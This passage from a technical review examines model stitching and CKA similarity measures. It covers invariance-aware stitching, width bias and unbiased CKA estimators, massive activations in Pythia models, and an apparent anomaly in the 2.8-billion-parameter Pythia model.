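A trainable stitch might have removed the difference that Brown and colleagues found. Suppose a late layer has two coordinates, one for word overlap and one for syntactic evidence. The heuristic model outputs (1, 0) when it predicts entailment and (−1, 0) when it doesn't. The generalizing model outputs (0, 1) or (0, −1), and its classifier uses only the second coordinate. With identity stitching from the heuristic model, that classifier always receives 0 and can't distinguish the two cases. A trained stitch can swap the coordinates. The stitched model then does well on MNLI, where overlap usually predicts the right answer, but still misclassifies the doctor and lawyer example.

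Smith and colleagues, who stitched plain colors into a digit classifier, also showed this problem with both color and shape present. They gave each digit its own background color, so either cue was enough to identify the class. They then stitched models that had learned to use color into a receiver that had learned to use shape. At every layer they tried, the stitched model was more accurate than the receiver alone.

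Stitching also worked when the sender wasn't a trained model. One sender consisted of ten random vectors, one for each digit class, with noise added to produce 6,000 examples per class. Stitching these into the digit classifier also caused no loss of accuracy. With an ImageNet classifier as the receiver, clustered noise reached 100% accuracy at the later layers, compared with 76.1% for the intact classifier on real photographs. In another test, a digit classifier was stitched to itself, and the stitch was trained to shift every label by one, so that a 7 was classified as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers.

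As with the plain colors, these stitches probably succeed by moving well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues increased the noise around each cluster. Some stitches between real models also failed. A model trained on images with misleading textures reached at most 49.2% accuracy when they stitched it into the ImageNet classifier.

The drop that Brown and colleagues found across groups still holds, because their stitch had no trainable parameters. But if a trained stitch had produced no penalty, that wouldn't have shown that the two groups use the same strategy.

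Identity stitching can also be misleading, because it can succeed when two models compute their answers differently but represent them in the same place. If both BERT groups had represented entailment as a 1 in the same coordinate of the last layer, stitching there would have reduced MNLI performance only slightly, even though the groups computed that value differently.

### Invariance-aware stitching

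Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, kept the trainable stitch but changed its training data. Their method uses the sender's invariances, which are changes to an input that leave the sender's representation of it the same. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's lower layers represent the result almost exactly as they represent the original. They train the stitch on these artificial images to reproduce the receiver's own response to them, then test it on ordinary images.

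For example, a sender might recognize cats only by a colored pixel added to every cat picture. The artificial image has to preserve the pixel, but it needn't contain anything like a cat. A receiver that recognizes cats by their appearance will respond to this image as it would to noise, so the stitch can't learn to map the sender's signal for the pixel to the receiver's signal for a cat. If both models rely on the same features, the artificial image preserves what the receiver needs, and the stitch can learn the correct mapping.

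The training target must come from the receiver. If the stitch were trained on the original labels, it would get nearly the same vector and the same label as in ordinary training, and could again learn to map the pixel to a cat.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method on senders ranging from a copy of the receiver to a model trained on images with such pixel shortcuts. The receiver was an ordinary classifier of small photographs. They scored how closely the stitched model's class probabilities matched those of the intact receiver. Even the shortcut model looked highly similar to the receiver in deep layers with ordinary stitching. With the new method, its agreement quickly fell to chance as the stitch moved deeper. Agreement fell less sharply for a model that differed from the receiver only in its random seed. When they used the original labels as the target, the shortcut model again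 looked similar, as expected.

They also tested whether a stitch would exploit a shortcut that neither model had learned. They added the telltale pixels only to the images used to train and test the stitch. Ordinary stitches used the pixels to improve agreement, and the new method greatly reduced this, often to almost zero.

The results depend on what the stitch is trained to match in the receiver. In vision transformers, matching the final class probabilities generally gave the highest agreement, but made it easier for the stitch to use shortcuts. For one vision transformer, this method also failed to find a good match between the model and itself on a larger set of images. Matching the representation at the stitch was stricter and gave lower similarity overall.

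All of these experiments used image classifiers. The method would need some adaptation for BERT, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. One option is to adjust the vectors that represent the words. Another is to look for pairs of real sentences that a heuristic model represents almost identically, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." If a generalizing model responds to the two sentences differently, no stitch from the heuristic model can reproduce both responses.

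## Comparing Pythia models of different sizes

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built to study how models change with size and during training. The models share a tokenizer and training text, and EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each, the first taken before training began. Brown and colleagues used the versions trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed, from 70 million parameters up to 6.9 billion, the second-largest size.

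The researchers joined Pile documents end to end, cut them into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and recorded the residual stream after each transformer block. They treated each sequence as one batch, with one row per token, then computed CKA for every pair of layers and averaged the scores over 1,000 batches. The scores therefore reflect relationships between tokens in the same sequence, not differences between sequences.

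### Correcting for wide layers

The residual stream of the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 4,096 dimensions, four times the number of tokens in a batch. In this situation ordinary CKA gives high scores even to unrelated representations. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. If both have n rows and d columns, it simplifies to

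CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

With 1,024 tokens, two random representations have a similarity score of about 0.33 at width 512 and about 0.80 at width 4,096, so larger models would look more alike just because they are wider.

The inflation comes from each token's dot product with itself. If every coordinate has variance 1, that product is about 4,096, while the product of two different tokens typically has a magnitude of about 64. A batch has 1,024 self-products and about a million others, but the self-products make up 80% of the sum of squares. They are large and positive in both models, so the two lists of products look similar.

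The unbiased estimator leaves them out. Let K and L be the tables of dot products between all pairs of tokens in the two models, and set their diagonals to zero. Then

HSIC₁(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣK)(ΣL) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

CKA = HSIC₁(K, L) / √(HSIC₁(K, K) · HSIC₁(L, L))

where ΣK and ΣL are the sums of all entries, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i. HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. The first term compares the two tables, and the other two correct for their averages. Brown and colleagues' appendix omits the square root. Without it, a layer compared with itself would not generally score 1, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.

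Brown and colleagues took the estimator from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), which averages the HSIC values over random batches before dividing. That procedure converges to the score for the whole dataset. They instead divided within each batch and averaged the results, which is not guaranteed to converge to that score.

Width can distort conclusions about scale. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reexamined evidence that networks become more alike as they grow. When they compared each score with scores for shuffled data, most of the convergence measured by CKA disappeared. They also showed that reporting only the best-matching pair of layers favors deep models, which have more pairs to choose from. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by showing results for every pair of layers.

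### Blocks of similar layers and one exception

The layers of the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell into three groups: the first three layers, the last layer, and everything in between. CKA was high within each group and low between groups. Nguyen and colleagues had found similar blocks in large image classifiers.

The early layers of the models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters resembled those of the 6.9-billion model. The middle layers of the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models also resembled those of the 6.9-billion model, but the 2.8-billion model's didn't. They had low CKA with the middle layers of every other model in the study with at least a billion parameters. The 2.8-billion model's first block also had two layers instead of three. These differences don't show up in the family's performance, since loss and benchmark scores improve steadily with size.

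Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be the size of the 2.8-billion model's attention heads. Each head has 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models and 256 in the 1-billion model. Pythia uses a quarter of these dimensions to encode token positions, so the 2.8-billion model has fewer of those too.

They didn't test this explanation, but existing models could be used for a first check. The 70-million, 160-million and 410-million parameter models have 64-dimensional heads. If small heads cause the difference, the 410-million model's middle layers should also differ from those of the larger models. The published charts compare the models below a billion parameters only with themselves, although the paper's introduction reports similar early layers from 70 million to 1 billion.

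In those charts, layers within a model become more alike as size increases to a billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues could vary width and depth separately in their image classifiers, but in Pythia both generally increase with size while loss falls. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the falling loss could explain the trend equally well.

### Similarity before training

Brown and colleagues think early layers may be alike because every model first has to combine tokens into more useful units, such as "birthday party". But a shared tokenizer could produce much of the similarity without any learning. Suppose two models of widths 2,048 and 4,096 each assign a random vector to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose also that 1% of the pairs of positions in a sequence hold the same token, since common tokens such as "the" recur often. Those pairs have large dot products in both models,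 and the rest have products near zero. Even the unbiased CKA is then about 0.96.

Untrained models can also have representations that look similar beyond their first layers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from several families and found an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. The overlap between each input's nearest neighbors also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Repeating the Pythia comparison on the untrained snapshots would show how much of the early similarity the models learned.

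### A single token can dominate the score

CKA is also sensitive to outliers. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and colleagues (2022, 2023) showing that shifting the representations of a subset of inputs can change the score, and that manipulating CKA is possible without changing what the network does.

In image classifiers, a few inputs can create the blocks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) reports that a small set of images produced far larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the blocks in all three networks tested, and 1% was enough in one of them.

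Language models have a more extreme version of this. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied massive activations, extremely large values that usually appear on the first token of a sequence. In the middle layers of several models, including Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the length of that token's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If one token in a batch of 1,024 is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length.

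*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the jump happens within a single layer and that the large vector then keeps nearly the same direction. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors reach a similar length. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues measured these activations in nine Pythia models and found that the first one to three layers and the last one or two differ from the rest. The boundaries between these groups of layers are close to those between the blocks that Brown and colleagues found.

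The unbiased estimator removes only part of the effect, because it drops the long token's product with itself but keeps its products with the other 1,023 tokens. If these products are 1,000 times the usual size, the sum of their squares is about 2,000 times the sum for all the products between ordinary tokens. The estimator also subtracts their average, which leaves mainly their variation from token to token.

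CKA then depends almost entirely on one number per token, its component along the long token's direction. That number changes little from layer to layer if the direction stays fixed and the residual stream carries most of each vector forward. Blocks could therefore appear even if the layers differ considerably in other directions. A simple test would be to leave the first token out of every batch, though separators between documents can also have massive activations.

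### Could this explain the 2.8-billion-parameter model?

The 2.8-billion-parameter model would have low CKA with the others if its ordinary tokens varied differently along the long token's direction. The same would happen if its long token were less extreme, because its scores would then depend on many directions, while the other models' scores depended mainly on one.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also found the 2.8-billion-parameter model unusual, though they did not compute CKA. The middle layers generally stand out more clearly from the early and late ones in larger Pythia models, but the researchers name this model as an exception with noisier data. They also fitted a curve to the growth of massive activations during training. On average across layers, the curve explained 96.9% of the variation in this model and at least 98.2% in every other model with 160 million or more parameters.

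Their results also suggest a link between head size and massive activations. They trained a model to predict the eventual size of these activations from the architecture, and it predicted smaller ones for models with more attention heads per dimension of the residual stream. In Pythia, that ratio is one divided by the head dimension, so models with 80-dimensional heads should have smaller massive activations than models with 128-dimensional heads. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one family in which the smaller models also tend to have smaller heads.

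A different similarity measure offers another way to check the anomaly. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) applied four measures to 11 models of about 7 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, the measures' rankings of model pairs by similarity had an average correlation of only 0.35. One model, Falcon, looked unusual on two measures but much less so on the other two.

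Comparing nearest neighbors would work well for Pythia, because one very long vector has little effect on which ordinary tokens are closest to each other. Gröger and colleagues found that, after calibration, neighbor overlap still increased with scale but CKA no longer did. If tokens in the 2.8-billion-parameter model had much the same neighbors as in the other models, a few dominant directions would be a likely cause of its low CKA.

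### Similar representations, different answers

Even a reliable CKA score would be weak evidence of whether two models behave alike. Usama and Chang gave their models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the representations of the last input token. Average CKA in the middle layers was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

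The direction of that difference is uncertain because Usama and Chang give the uncorrected formula for CKA, which produces higher scores for smaller sets of problems, and the two sets differ in size. There is better evidence that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on those that most of them solved, both by CKA (0.897 against 0.830) and by neighbor overlap (0.645 against 0.584). In mathematics, however, CKA was higher on the easier problems.

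### Stitching models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models, in both directions. They chose layers whose representations were highly correlated and measured next-token loss on web text:

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
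|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For Pythia, the penalty was 0.85 when the smaller model was the sender and 0.61 when it was the receiver. Chen and colleagues concluded that the weaker model limits performance. It can't supply features it never computed when it is the sender, and its upper layers can't make full use of a richer representation when it is the receiver. Consistent with this, none of the stitched models did better than the smaller model alone.

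But the weaker model can't be the only limit, because both Pythia combinations had clearly higher losses than the 70-million model's own 3.60. When Chen and colleagues mapped the 160-million model's representation into the smaller model's space and back, the larger model's loss rose only from 3.14 to 3.29, so the smaller space kept most of the information the larger model needed. Yet the loss was 4.21 when the 70-million model's upper layers received the same mapped vectors, so much of that information was probably in a form they couldn't use. The training encouraged this to some extent, because it rewarded maps for undoing each other as well as for matching the receiving model.

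These penalties aren't directly comparable with those for GeLU and SoLU, because Brown and colleagues trained their stitches on the task loss, while Chen and colleagues used direct matching. Direct matching trains a stitch only to reproduce the receiver's own representation, even if a different one would improve the receiver's predictions. Its squared error also gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not they affect predictions. Training on the task loss would probably reduce both Pythia penalties and might make one of them negative.

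Brown and colleagues did not stitch the Pythia models. One could stitch the middle layers of the 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter models into the 6.9-billion-parameter model, training each stitch on the task loss. An affine stitch can shrink or stretch dominant directions, so if the 2.8-billion model differs only in these directions, it should stitch about as well as the 1.4-billion model or better. If its stitching penalty were much larger, that would suggest that it differs in more than a few dominant directions.
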